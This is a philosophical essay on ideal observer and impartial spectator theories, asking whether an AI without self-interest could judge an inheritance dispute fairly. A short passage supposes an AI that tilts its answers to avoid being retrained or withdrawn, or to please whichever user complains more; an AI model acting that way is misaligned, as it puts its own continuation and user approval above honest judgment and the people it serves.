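# Ideal observers, impartial spectators and AI without self-interest

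## What disinterest, impartiality and moral authority mean

Some philosophers tie moral authority to disinterest. On their view, the right thing to do in a dispute is whatever a judge would approve if the judge knew the facts, had nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, and had a few other qualities. Adam Smith developed one version in the eighteenth century, calling the judge an impartial spectator, and Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in 1952 with his ideal observer. The idea now has a practical use because people put moral questions to AI systems, which may have no self-interest.

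Suppose two siblings inherit a house worth 300,000, which their parent's will divides equally. One of them left paid work for six years to nurse the parent. They disagree about whether the nursing should change the split, so they ask an AI what would be fair. The AI values the care at 10,000 a year. It sets aside 60,000 for the carer and halves the remaining 240,000, which would give the carer 180,000 and the other sibling 120,000. The other sibling asks why the AI's answer should have any authority.

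One answer is that the AI has no stake in the result, whereas an aunt might favour one side and a solicitor might profit from a longer quarrel. That answer fails to distinguish several properties that a judge can have separately.

### Disinterest and the words close to it

A disinterested judge has no stake in the outcome and does not favour any party merely because of who they are, while an uninterested judge does not care about the case. English speakers have confused the two words for centuries. According to Merriam-Webster's *disinterested*, "uninterested" originally meant impartial and took on its present meaning around the eighteenth century, while "disinterested" now has both senses, with "free from selfish interest" still the more frequent. A bored juror with no connection to anyone in the courtroom is both disinterested and uninterested. If the same juror owned shares in the defendant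 company, they would be uninterested but not disinterested. The siblings need an adviser who has no stake but will still pay attention to what six years of nursing involved.

Impartiality is harder to define, because a person is impartial only towards a particular group and in a particular respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which someone is impartial towards a group in some respect if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial between her children in the care she gives them and, in a quite different way, between job candidates on merit. She can also prefer her own children to everyone else's without being inconsistent.

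Gert's definition is formal, so a choice can satisfy it and still be wrong. The encyclopedia gives an example close to the siblings' quarrel. A parent must give an heirloom to one of two sons, Bill and Phil, and has promised it to Phil several times. Tossing a coin would be impartial between them but would ignore the promise. An equal split of the house is likewise impartial. So is the division into 180,000 and 120,000, provided the judge would have awarded the larger share to whichever sibling did the nursing. But if six years of care create a claim on the house, the equal split ignores it, much as the coin toss ignores Phil's claim to the heirloom.

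Moral impartiality requires more than Gert's definition does, because the judge must give the same weight to the same considerations, whoever is affected. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal illustrates the difference. A court that gave every accused person a year in jail, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally but not as equals. Even moral impartiality doesn't settle which considerations count. For example, a judge who thinks care within a family should never be given a price can be as impartial as one who prices it at 10,000 a year.

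Impartiality does not require disinterest. A parent who judges fairly against her own child has a great deal at stake but sets it aside. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, calls this artificial impartiality, because the judge has to adopt a perspective that is not her own. He calls impartiality natural when someone has no interest in favouring either side to begin with, and therefore deserves no particular credit for being fair. An example is a reviewer who never learns the name of an article's author. Frazer invites theorists of justice to imagine an impartial alien advising space colonists on how to share out a planet, and an AI without a stake would be a similar adviser.

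An adviser can also be disinterested without being impartial. An adviser who has never met the siblings and likes neither better might still habitually count nursing by a son as a sacrifice and nursing by a daughter as something daughters are expected to do. This adviser gains nothing from the verdict, but gives the same six years of nursing more weight if a son did it than if a daughter did.

Neutrality means not taking sides, even when one side is in the right. The United Nations distinguishes it from impartiality in its peacekeeping principles, under which peacekeepers should be impartial towards the parties to a conflict but not neutral in carrying out their mandate. A good referee penalises infractions, whichever team commits them. A neutral mediator might help the siblings talk but decline to name a figure, while an impartial judge can tell one of them to give up 30,000.

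Being disinterested is different from being dispassionate. A referee can love football and badly want to see a good match without caring who wins. Such a referee is disinterested but far from emotionless. A dispassionate judge is free of the emotions that distort judgment. An executor who calmly cheats the heirs for money is dispassionate but not disinterested. Authors differ on whether being dispassionate rules out emotion altogether. Firth's ideal observer cannot feel any, while Smith's impartial spectator judges by means of shared feeling.

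However, a referee can have a stake in a match without favouring either team by name. If this referee thinks a good match is one with a close score, a penalty against the leading team helps produce the match the referee wants. An AI that aimed above all to send both siblings away content could go wrong in a similar way, by shifting its figure towards whichever of them complained more.

"Impersonal" is the most demanding of these words. An impersonal judgment gives no weight to anyone's particular position or ties. Henry Sidgwick described it as the point of view of the universe, from which one person's good matters no more than another's. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire allows time to rescue only one of two people, an archbishop whose writings will benefit thousands or a chambermaid, one should rescue the archbishop, even if the chambermaid is one's own mother. In the case of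 the house, an impersonal judge might ask whether strangers need the 300,000 more than either heir does, while an impartial judge can set that question aside and decide between the two siblings as siblings. The philosopher Brad Hooker allows for this by distinguishing a rule's content from its application. A rule that parents must look after their own children requires partiality, but an official can still apply it impartially to every family.

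### What a judge can have at stake

A stake is anything the judge stands to gain or lose by the verdict, including through someone the judge favours. Frazer's way of sorting people in a dispute gives a start. A party is anyone whose own first-order interests the outcome affects, where a first-order interest is one that makes no reference to other interests. Everybody else is a spectator. But spectators can have higher-order interests, meaning interests in how somebody else's interests fare, and these bias them too. For an AI asked about the house, the candidates are:

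- Its own welfare. This is a stake only if things can go well or badly for the AI, and only if the verdict makes some difference to that.
- Its survival, or its continued operation in its present form. If developers withdraw or retrain systems that displease users, and a system acts so as to avoid this, it has something to lose by giving the sibling who is asking an unwelcome figure.
- Its attachments. Frazer's example is parents judging a fight between their own child and another family's, each sure that their own was in the right. An assistant that had kept the carer company through six years of night shifts might lean the same way, if it can form attachments at all.
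- The interests of whoever employs or built it. A company that sells subscriptions does better when the paying sibling likes the answer. The AI could want nothing whatever and its answers could still tilt towards the company's revenue.

The fourth item is easy to overlook because people tend to look for selfish motives in the AI itself. The builder's interests are also distinct from the builder's values. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that what people currently call AI ethics extends the ethics of the designers, and sometimes of the users, since engineers choose the values and train the system to follow them. If Lu is right, a company with no financial stake in inheritance disputes would still pass on to its AI its view of what family care is worth.

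Frazer counts commitment to a principle as a first-order interest. He points out that saints who cared only about impartial principles could still come into conflict, because they might disagree about what impartiality demands. It seems better to distinguish commitment to a principle from having a personal stake. A judge devoted to equal shares gains nothing personally when the siblings split the house equally. The judge's principle may still be mistaken, and removing personal stakes doesn't fix that.

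Some evidence suggests that people already see AI as having less at stake than humans. In the third of five experiments reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), 299 participants read about a bank that paid its executives according to profit and had put either an AI or a human in charge of upholding ethical rules. On a seven-point scale of ulterior motives, participants gave the AI an average of 3.02 and the human 4.36. In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants that the agent, AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Ratings of ulterior motive rose for both, but the AI's remained lower, at 4.84 against 5.34.

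These numbers measure what people assume about AI, and they may assume too much, since the bank had the same interest in profit whichever agent it appointed. The agent also only had to uphold rules that somebody else had made, and Nyilasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people resisted letting AI make moral decisions itself. An AI with that limited role would carry out the parent's will and give each sibling 150,000. But the siblings have asked whether the will is fair, which calls for a moral decision.

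### Three kinds of authority

If the AI really has no stake, how much weight the siblings should give its figure depends on what kind of authority it has.

A judge has constitutive authority when the judge's approval makes an act right, just as the scores in a skating final make someone the champion. Ideal observer theory in its plainest form gives this authority to a hypothetical judge. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe builds a version on Smith's impartial spectator, in which only the responses of people under the right conditions set the standard of moral correctness. He distinguishes this from the view that such responses are merely evidence of a rightness that exists independently of them.

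On that second view the judge has evidential authority, meaning that the verdict is good evidence of what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the term "theoretical authority" for a judgment that gives others a reason to believe something, and its standard example is a doctor's diagnosis. The diagnosis does not make the patient ill, and a good doctor is sometimes wrong.

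Practical authority concerns action. A judge has it when the verdict gives people a reason to comply even if they would have judged otherwise. Most theorists consider such reasons content-independent, meaning they come from who issued the directive and not from what it says. Joseph Raz adds that such a directive pre-empts some of the opposing reasons, so the person subject to it no longer acts on them. This pre-emption can be limited in scope. For example, a manager's instruction may pre-empt an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

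An AI could have any one of these without the others. If it has an excellent record on family disputes, which independent people have checked, the other sibling has good reason to believe that 180,000 and 120,000 is the fair division, but may still have no duty to obey the AI, since neither sibling agreed to do so. The AI would then have only evidential authority. Suppose instead that nobody knows how good the AI is, but the siblings sign an agreement to accept whatever figure it returns. Many philosophers treat consent as a source of practical authority, and here it would bind the siblings to the figure without making the figure more likely to be fair, just as it would if they had agreed to settle the matter by tossing a coin.

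An ideal observer with only constitutive authority would make a division right by approving of it, but would not inform the siblings of anything or instruct them to do anything. Frazer complains that nobody can consult anything even close to Firth's ideal observer. An AI that met every condition for an ideal observer would be little more use to the siblings unless they could tell that it did. If they could, its verdicts would also be perfect evidence of which division is right. Lacking a stake would not be enough to give an AI constitutive authority, since every constitutive theory requires other qualities too.

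The claim that matters most to the siblings is the evidential one, that the AI's figure is a better guide to a fair division than the aunt's, the solicitor's or their own. Frazer holds that standing outside a conflict is necessary but not sufficient for complete natural impartiality, because a spectator can take a liking to one side for no reason at all. On Ben-Moshe's reading, Smith thought that actual onlookers go wrong by having a personal stake and by not knowing the relevant facts. An AI with no stake that has heard only the carer's account of those six years avoids the first problem but not the second. The question is whether the lack of a stake makes an AI a better moral judge than a person, and what else it needs before the siblings should trust its answer.

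## Firth's ideal observer

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gives the best-known description of a perfect moral judge, which he uses to explain what people mean when they call something right. (Catalogues give the year as 1951, but the journal issue is dated March 1952.) On his analysis, "x is right" means roughly that any ideal observer would react to x with some form of approval under certain conditions. An ideal observer is anyone who meets six requirements: being omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient, disinterested (having no stake), dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

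If it is right for the carer to receive 180,000 and the other sibling 120,000, an ideal observer would approve of that division. If the observer would approve only of 150,000 each, the siblings' AI has made a mistake. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, holds that the observer's approval makes something right and is not merely evidence that it is right.

### Absolutist, dispositional and objectivist

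Firth described his analysis with these three words, and he used each in a special sense.

Firth used "absolutist" to mean only "not relativistic", as Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, and not to mean that moral rules allow no exceptions. He counted an analysis as relativistic if it contains egocentric terms, whose meaning varies with the speaker. "That is fair" would be relativistic if it meant "I approve of that". The carer could then call the AI's division fair, the other sibling could call it unfair, and both would be telling the truth about their own feelings. On Firth's analysis, they contradict each other because both are making claims about how any ideal observer would react. Theories that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind often cannot easily explain how people can disagree at all. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral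 Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this difficulty because it is both absolutist and dispositional.

A dispositional statement is about what would happen under certain conditions. A sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water, because it would dissolve if it did. Likewise, "any ideal observer would approve of this division" can be true even if no ideal observer ever looks at the division. Firth's analysis doesn't require an ideal observer to exist, so an atheist can accept it, although Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would partly describe God.

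"Objectivist" is the most confusing of the three. For Firth, an analysis is objectivist if it allows some ethical statements to be true even in a world with no experiencing subjects, past, present or future. His own analysis qualifies because a statement about how an observer would react can be true even if no observer exists. In 1959 the philosopher Richard Brandt suggested a different usage, calling a theory subjectivist if it takes ethical assertions to imply that somebody has, or would have under certain conditions, some attitude towards something. Firth's theory is subjectivist by that test. The two philosophers can still agree that, on Firth's theory, rightness depends on the attitudes a hypothetical person would have and not on those of any actual person.

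### The six traits

Firth arrived at the traits by considering how people already assess one another as moral judges. People sometimes decline to judge a question because they know too little, cannot picture what is at issue, or are too close to someone involved. An ideal observer has none of these limitations.

The observer's first characteristic is omniscience, which prevents it from approving of the wrong thing because it has missed an important fact. Suppose the AI does not know that the carer lived rent-free in the parent's house for all six years, saving 5,000 a year. If the observer would subtract the 30,000 saved from the value of the nursing, the carer's claim falls from 60,000 to 30,000. Splitting the remaining 270,000 equally then gives the carer 165,000 in total and the other sibling 135,000, so the missing fact changes each share by 15,000.

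Firth's ideal observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, including the number of bricks in the house, rather than informed only of the relevant ones. Firth's reason, which Campbell quotes, is that nobody can say which facts are relevant without already having the concept of an ideal observer. A fact is irrelevant to the rightness of an act if an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way with or without knowing it. Defining the observer as someone who knows the relevant facts would therefore be circular.

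Brandt thought that a weaker requirement would be enough. On his proposal, a fact is relevant if vivid awareness of it would change the reaction of a judge who has the other traits but no particular set of beliefs. Firth replied that a fact can seem irrelevant when the judge is missing some other fact. For example, a man might promise to marry one woman and then marry another. A judge who knows that he wasn't married to the first woman, but hasn't heard about the engagement, won't react to the wedding as a broken promise.

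Campbell repairs Brandt's proposal by giving the observer all the facts and then removing them one by one, in every possible order. A fact is relevant if removing it changes the observer's reaction in at least one order. The order matters because one fact can mask another. Suppose the carer's lost pay and broken nights are each enough to make the observer favour a larger share for the carer. Removing the lost pay first makes no difference, but removing it after the broken nights does. This seems to answer Firth's charge of circularity, since the observer's reactions identify the relevant facts without anyone having to list them beforehand. It doesn't give the siblings a shortcut, though, because Campbell offers it as a definition, not a procedure anyone could carry out, and he allows that every non-moral fact might turn out to be relevant.

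An observer could know every fact about an experience and still have only a faint idea of what it was like. Firth therefore added omnipercipience, the ability to visualise all the actual facts and the consequences of every possible act, at once and as vividly as if one were perceiving them. He argued that people are better moral judges when they can picture the facts more clearly, and suggested that they fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they imagine strangers' joys and sorrows less vividly.

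In the siblings' case, the requirement to imagine everything at once rules out a judge who reads "woke four times a night" in the carer's diary and treats it as one more entry to price. It also rules out a judge who pictures the nights of nursing so intensely as to lose sight of the other sibling's situation, and who favours the carer just because that story is more vivid. The other sibling may have spent the same years travelling to the house every weekend, or may need the money to keep a home.

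### Disinterest as Firth defined it

Firth defined a disinterested observer as one who has no particular interests. On his definition, a person has a particular interest in something if they desire it, believe it has a certain particular property, and would desire it less or not at all without that belief, with all their other beliefs unchanged. A property is particular if defining it requires a proper name or an egocentric word such as "I", "my" or "this". Any other property is general.

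Suppose an aunt wants the carer to receive 180,000 because the carer is her goddaughter. "Being my goddaughter" is a particular property because it contains "my". To test her interest, imagine she learns that the baptism records were wrong and the carer is not her goddaughter, but changes none of her other beliefs. If she stops wanting the carer to receive the larger share, her interest was particular and she is not disinterested. If she would want the same for anybody who had given up six years of paid work to nurse a parent, her interest rests on a general property, which Firth's definition allows.

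The definition rules out both self-interest and favouritism, the two things people usually mean by having a stake. A solicitor who wants a quarrel to continue because it will increase their own fees has a particular interest, and so does a friend who wants one named person to win. An AI that favoured an answer because that answer would keep the AI in service would have one too. These interests disqualify all three as ideal observers. A disinterested observer may still want many things, such as less suffering or more kept promises, provided the desire does not depend on who in particular suffers or made the promise.

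A judge who is disinterested in this sense can still have serious faults. The adviser who values a son's nursing above a daughter's may have no particular interest, because "being a daughter" is a general property and the adviser could apply the prejudice to every family, including their own. An AI's wish to leave every user content would also be general. Firth has to rely on his other requirements to exclude these judges. Perhaps nobody who knew everything about daughters' lives and imagined it vividly would keep the prejudice, but that is a claim about psychology and does not follow from the definition of disinterest.

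### What Firth meant by "dispassionate"

Emotion can distort a verdict even when the judge doesn't want either party to win. An executor might have no preference about who gets the money and yet judge one sibling's case harshly because that sibling insulted him at the funeral. Firth requires the ideal observer to be dispassionate, which rules out this executor.

Firth excluded only emotions directed at particular individuals as such, including jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, though some descriptions of his observer make it incapable of feeling anything. The excluded emotions are the emotional counterparts of particular interests. The executor's resentment of one sibling is such an emotion, but distress at anyone being left to nurse a dying parent alone is not.

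Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, who have proposed software that would advise people on moral questions, read "dispassionate" as excluding love and compassion. The passage Campbell quotes on those virtues doesn't support such a broad reading. In it, Firth wrote that attributing love and compassion to the observer was unnecessary, but he said expressly that it would not be a logical mistake. He thought that whatever they contribute to judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Firth's definition does, however, exclude love for one sibling as that particular individual.

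The philosopher Jonathan Harrison, who published a commentary on Firth's paper in 1956, objected to the requirement altogether. Campbell reports that Harrison found Adam Smith's spectator more plausible because sympathy arouses that spectator's passions. If Firth excluded only emotions towards individuals as such, he and Harrison disagreed less than the word "dispassionate" suggests.

### Consistency and normality

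Firth's observer must be consistent, which means that it always reacts in the same way to the same act. A judge who approves of 180,000 for the carer on Monday and 165,000 on Tuesday, with the same facts in mind, fails this requirement and leaves the siblings without an answer. The requirement applies to the observer's reactions, since it does not have to state anything. It rules out a verdict that varies with the judge's mood or with which sibling describes the case. It does not guarantee a good verdict, because a judge could be just as consistent in giving carers nothing.

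The final requirement, that the observer be normal in all other respects, is needed because the other traits don't completely determine its reaction. If they did, consistency would follow from them, and neither consistency nor normality would need to be listed. But a being could know and imagine everything, favour nobody, and contemplate six years of nursing without approving or disapproving of anything. Normality gives the observer the concerns that such a being lacks. On Campbell's reading, a Firthian observer comes to care about things for their own sake much as ordinary people do, except where the idealised traits make a difference. In the siblings' case, this rules out a judge who is indifferent to exhaustion and gratitude.

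Much then depends on the word "normal". Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason to suppose Firth's observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy, other things being equal. Most people do approve of it, but some enjoy others' misery or are indifferent to it, so citing the majority answers Henson only if "normal" excludes these people. Campbell points out that if it excludes them merely because they are rare, an accident that killed everybody else would make them normal, and the standard of rightness would change with the population.

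A defender of Firth can tie normality permanently to what people are like now. This would keep the accident from changing what is right. But David Lewis observed that people might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and that the same way of fixing the standard would then have made those things values. Lewis found this disturbing but still accepted a theory of this general type. Campbell prefers to replace normality with a requirement that the observer care impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures. He admits that this builds something morally important into the observer, and critics regard that as another form of circularity.

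### Why the observer knows only non-moral facts

Firth's observer knows whether the parent promised the carer something and, if so, exactly what the promise led the carer to give up. It also knows what the neighbours think about paying relatives for care. It does not start out knowing that the promise ought to be kept or that the care deserves payment, because those are moral facts.

If the observer already knew moral facts, the analysis would be circular. "The larger share is right" would mean that someone who already knew whether the larger share was right would approve of it. That is presumably true, but a person who didn't understand "right" would learn nothing from it. It would also reverse the explanation Firth wanted, in which the division is right because the observer would approve of it.

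The same problem limits what the observer's reaction can be. If the reaction were a belief that the division is right, the analysis would explain "right" in terms of a belief about what is right. Campbell's own theory avoids this by excluding all attitudes that aim at truth, such as belief, and counting only attitudes such as desires, hopes and fears. Kawall says that an action is right if a suitably virtuous, omniscient observer would deem it right. This would also be circular if he did not add that deeming an action right is a certain form of approval.

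### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

Firth's analysis is a standard of rightness, meaning that it gives the conditions an act must meet to be right. He did not recommend that the siblings try to imagine being omniscient. Kawall cites the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who pointed out in 1997 that Firth nowhere tells people to emulate the ideal observer when they reason about particular situations. A standard of rightness need not supply a method for deciding what to do, just as a definition of good health need not include instructions for becoming healthy.

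Kawall gives the example of a father who runs into a burning house to save his child. The father acts out of love, without asking what an ideal observer would think, and the observer could approve of the rescue all the more for that reason. An impartial observer can approve of the rescue because, as Stark argued, an impartial standard can endorse partial acts.

An act can also meet the standard by luck. Kawall describes a lunatic who puts fluoride in a village's water to poison everyone, but happens to add the amount that gives them stronger teeth. On his view the act is right, although the lunatic deserves no praise. Conversely, someone who takes proper care can be morally justified in doing something that turns out not to be right, if they could not have known an important fact. An AI that proposed 180,000 and 120,000 after asking both siblings for everything relevant might be justified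 in this sense, even if neither mentioned the rent. An AI that relied on the carer's account when it could have questioned the other sibling would have a much weaker excuse.

The distinction also answers critics who dislike the observer's remoteness. Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher, wants methods of moral thinking that humans are capable of. She recommends dialogue, because other people often notice prejudices we cannot see in ourselves. Kawall replies that a defender of ideal observers can adopt her recommendation. If talking helps the siblings discover a bias or a missing fact, it should bring their judgments closer to the observer's. Whether it brings them close enough is a separate question about moral knowledge.

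### Brandt's and Hare's versions

Harrison suggested that the theory should be about ideal reactions instead of ideal observers. An ordinary person who is ignorant and biased about most things may still react to one case just as a good judge would. Brandt's "qualified attitude method", which he set out in *Ethical Theory* (1959), turns a similar idea into a way of deciding moral questions. It starts from the attitudes people already have and discards any that are partial, are uninformed, come from an abnormal state of mind, or cannot fit into a consistent and general set of attitudes.

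The other sibling objects to getting 30,000 less than an equal split would give. On Brandt's method, that sibling should ask whether they would still object if they had been the carer, and whether they object only because they don't know how much nursing the carer did. They should also ask whether the objection formed in the week after the funeral, when grief would have distorted almost any judgment, and whether it conflicts with their attitude to similar cases, such as a cousin who nursed an uncle and whom everyone thought the family should repay. If the objection passes all four tests, it counts as evidence against the AI's division.

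This requires far less than Firth's theory, since nobody has to be omniscient or guess what an omniscient being would feel. But two people's attitudes can pass every test and still conflict. Brandt accepted this and, as Campbell notes, defended a relativistic version of the ideal observer theory in his exchange with Firth, in which moral truth can vary from one person or group to another. The carer and the other sibling might both apply the method perfectly and reach different figures. Brandt would then lack the further standard that Firth's absolutist analysis was meant to provide, by which one of them must be mistaken.

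Campbell notes that R. M. Hare, summarising the ideal observer theory in 1972, described the observer as impartial and equally benevolent to everyone affected. Hare cited Firth for this view, although Firth had not required benevolence. Hare's own version, the "archangel" of *Moral Thinking* (1981), has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses such as bias towards itself. Unlike Firth's observer, which has reactions, the archangel reaches its verdict by reasoning.

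The reasoning depends on Hare's claim that a person who fully imagines another's suffering will acquire an equally strong preference not to suffer it if they were in the other's place. The archangel does this for everyone a choice affects. It then treats the resulting preferences as its own and looks for a prescription it could accept for every similar case, whichever position it occupied. This amounts to choosing whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength, so the archangel is a utilitarian. It becomes impartial by taking on everyone's preferences equally, rather than by losing its particular attachments as Firth's observer does.

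The two judges could therefore disagree about the house. Suppose the other sibling is deep in debt and needs an extra 30,000 far more than the carer does. Firth's observer might still approve of giving the carer the larger share in return for six years of nursing, if that is how a normal person with full information would react. The archangel would compare the strength of the preferences on each side, including any effects on other families. It would give the nursing no weight of its own, so it might prefer an equal split.

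Hare thought that ordinary people should usually follow fairly simple principles rather than imitate these calculations, because they have too little time and information and too easily persuade themselves that the total favours them. The principles are selected, through archangel-like thinking, for the good results of having people accept them. One might be that families should compensate a relative who gives up paid work to nurse a parent. The siblings would then have good reason to follow it and set aside the 60,000, even if an archangel that knew everything about them would have divided the house equally.

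## Smith's impartial spectator and Hume's general point of view

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, last revised in 1790), Smith started from real people judging one another, whereas Firth's observer and Hare's archangel are hypothetical. People watch one another, approve of some reactions and disapprove of others, and know that other people are watching them. Smith thought that moral standards grow out of this habit.

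### How the onlooker judges

Smith's onlooker judges by sympathy, which meant roughly what people now call empathy. She imagines being in another person's situation and compares what she feels with what the other person seems to feel. If the two feelings match, she approves of the other person's feeling as proper, a quality Smith called propriety. Otherwise, she disapproves. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, gives the example of a grown man crying over spilled milk. An onlooker who imagines having spilled the milk feels only slightly annoyed, so she judges his grief improper.

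Suppose the other sibling hears that the AI would give them 120,000 and is so angry that they stop speaking to the carer. A neighbour imagines expecting half the value of a house and getting 30,000 less. If imagining this only irritates her, she will think irritation is proper and rage is excessive.

Her feeling will usually be weaker than the sibling's, because imagining a loss is less intense than suffering one. Smith thought people badly want their feelings to agree, so both adjust. The onlooker tries to imagine the situation more fully, while the person affected calms down to a level others can share. Smith thought compassion came from the onlooker's effort and self-restraint from the effort of the person affected.

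Because the onlooker imagines the situation rather than just picking up the other person's mood, she can feel something that person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* mentions Smith's examples of gravely ill infants and the insane, for whom people feel a distress that the sufferers may not feel. Similarly, a carer who had stopped expecting thanks might not object to an equal split, but the neighbour could still feel aggrieved on the carer's behalf. The onlooker can therefore ask which feelings fit a situation, as well as which feelings people have.

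Judging an act's merit, Smith's term for whether it deserves reward or punishment, takes more steps. The onlooker imagines being the person who acted and asks whether she can go along with the motive. She also imagines being the person affected and notices whether she feels grateful or resentful. The act has merit if the motive was proper and she shares the gratitude, and it deserves blame if the motive was improper and she shares the resentment.

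In the siblings' case, the neighbour imagines being ill and having somebody get up four times a night to help her, and she feels grateful. She then imagines being the carer. If the carer acted from affection, the neighbour can share the motive, and the nursing deserves some reward. If the carer mainly wanted a bigger share of the house, the neighbour probably can't share that motive, and the nursing has less merit however much it helped the parent.

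The siblings have asked for a figure, and none of this settles whether the reward should be 60,000. According to the encyclopedia, one of the main objections to Smith is that he gives no clear procedure for particular cases. It suggests he would have replied, perhaps rightly, that philosophy can refine people's understanding of virtue but should not replace their ordinary ways of making decisions.

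### Judging oneself

Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could no more judge their own character than the beauty of their own face, because other people's reactions are the mirror in which we see our character. Children learn that others judge them and begin to picture their own behaviour as parents, teachers and friends would see it. They then find that these people are biased and often don't know what happened. So they imagine somebody who is informed and has no stake, and ask whether that person could share their feelings, which protects them from unfair verdicts. Smith described this as dividing himself into two people, one of whom examines the other, and by conscience he meant the imagined examiner.

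People do this because they want to deserve approval as well as to get it. Smith compared someone who wants only praise to a litigant who bribes the judges. He may win the case, but he can't take the verdict as assurance that he was in the right. A sibling who gave the AI a slanted account of the six years would be in a similar position. The AI might produce the figure the sibling wanted, but the sibling would have no reason to think it fair.

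Smith held that a person condemned by their neighbours can appeal to a higher court, the impartial spectator within. He admitted that this inner judge is not fully independent, and that when everyone else is loudly certain, it gives its verdict "with fear and hesitation". He described the case of Jean Calas, an innocent man executed in Toulouse for murdering his son. Shortly before he died, Calas asked the monk with him whether even he could believe him guilty. Smith thought that only belief in an all-seeing God could console someone in that position. People build the impartial spectator from the reactions of those around them, and it seems to remain somewhat dependent on those reactions.

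### The finger and the earthquake

Smith compared self-interest to a trick of perspective. A landscape of woods and mountains seemed only to fill the small window where he wrote. He could compare the mountains with the objects in his room only by imagining himself at a point about equally far from both. Similarly, a small loss of one's own looks larger than a stranger's disaster. To compare the two fairly, a person has to view them as a third person with no particular connection to either side would.

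Smith imagines an earthquake that swallows up all of China. A humane man in Europe hears the news, says how sorry he is, reflects on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculates about the effects on European trade. Then he returns to his business or pleasures as calmly as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake tonight if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he will sleep soundly despite the ruin of a hundred million people he has never seen.

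Smith then asked whether this man would let the hundred million die to keep his finger, and answered that nobody has ever been wicked enough to consider it. He credited conscience with stopping the man from acting on his selfish feelings, because he thought benevolence too feeble to overcome self-love. Conscience reminds the man that he is only one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it. On Smith's account, people heed the impartial spectator partly because they want their own character to be honourable.

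The passage also shows that having no stake can remove a competing interest without making someone care about others. If the man's finger is safe, he has nothing to lose, and he still sleeps soundly after hearing about China. In Smith's theory, concern for the hundred million lives has to come from sympathy and the wish to deserve approval.

Smith didn't think people should try to feel every distant misfortune as keenly as their own. He called moralists who demanded this "whining and melancholy", and argued that grieving over people one cannot help makes the griever miserable without doing the others any good. He did require people to act fairly when their choices affect others. Because communications and aid reach much further than they did in 1790, his argument about people one cannot help now covers fewer cases.

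For Smith, being one of a multitude does not mean that only totals matter. He held that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the money would help the poor man far more than its loss would hurt the rich man. By the same reasoning, a sibling deep in debt may not hide 30,000 of the estate, however little the carer would miss it. Hare's archangel would condemn the theft only if forbidding it satisfied people's preferences better overall. John Rawls objected that a sympathetic spectator merges everyone's desires into a single system, but Ben-Moshe argues that Smith's spectator keeps each person's interests and point of view separate.

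### Hume's general point of view

David Hume, Smith's friend, had already dealt with the effects of distance in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He described sympathy as something closer to contagion. In his account, we infer a person's feeling from their smile or frown, or from what has happened to them, and our idea of that feeling becomes so vivid that we feel it ourselves. He thought that moral judgment depends on such feelings, and that someone indifferent to human happiness and misery would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice.

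Moral judgment doesn't come straight from sympathy, though, because it doesn't vary with distance in the way sympathy does. The carer's friends feel more warmly about the carer than about an equally devoted nurse on another continent, but they don't conclude that the distant nurse is less kind. Hume thought this was because people correct for distance when they judge character, much as they do when they judge the size of a house that looks small from the far end of the street.

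They make the correction by taking up a common point of view. They consider how a person's character affects that person and those who deal with him or her, whom Hume called the "narrow circle", rather than how it affects themselves. They also consider what such a character usually does, and ignore luck as far as they can. If the carer had been just as devoted but had fallen ill in the second week, the nursing would have done the parent little good, yet Hume's judge would think no less of the carer's kindness. The neighbour, the other sibling and a stranger abroad can all take up this point of view, so they have some chance of agreeing. Their feelings may not change completely, and Hume noted that people often correct only what they say.

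Readers of Hume, including Firth and Rawls, have often taken this judge for an early ideal observer. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues that they misread him. An ideal observer would know all the actual effects of someone's character on everybody and respond to them with complete impartiality. Hume's judge considers how that kind of character normally affects a limited group of people.

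Sayre-McCord also defends Hume's choice. People need a shared standard because judgments made from private positions conflict, sometimes even when nobody is selfish, as when two parents each take their own child's side. A standard helps only if both parents can apply it and get the same result. If they tried to work out how an omniscient observer would respond, each would rely on their own beliefs about the effects on everybody, so they would disagree about the observer's response too. For colour words, people similarly settled on how things look to normally sighted humans in daylight. A being that could see ultraviolet would be of no use as a standard to speakers who couldn't tell what it saw.

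This is a good argument about which standard is useful, but it doesn't show that the useful standard is the correct one. Sayre-McCord allows that the ideal observer's inaccessibility doesn't settle the matter, since people might agree well enough if each did their best to estimate its response. He also considers someone who thinks pleasure is valuable no matter whose it is, and so would want the standard to cover all sentient beings. He answers on Hume's behalf that this person must first explain why pleasure has that value, given that people have no reason to care about those for whom they feel neither sympathy nor anything else. A defender of Firth would presumably reply that outsiders' suffering matters whether or not anyone sympathises with them.

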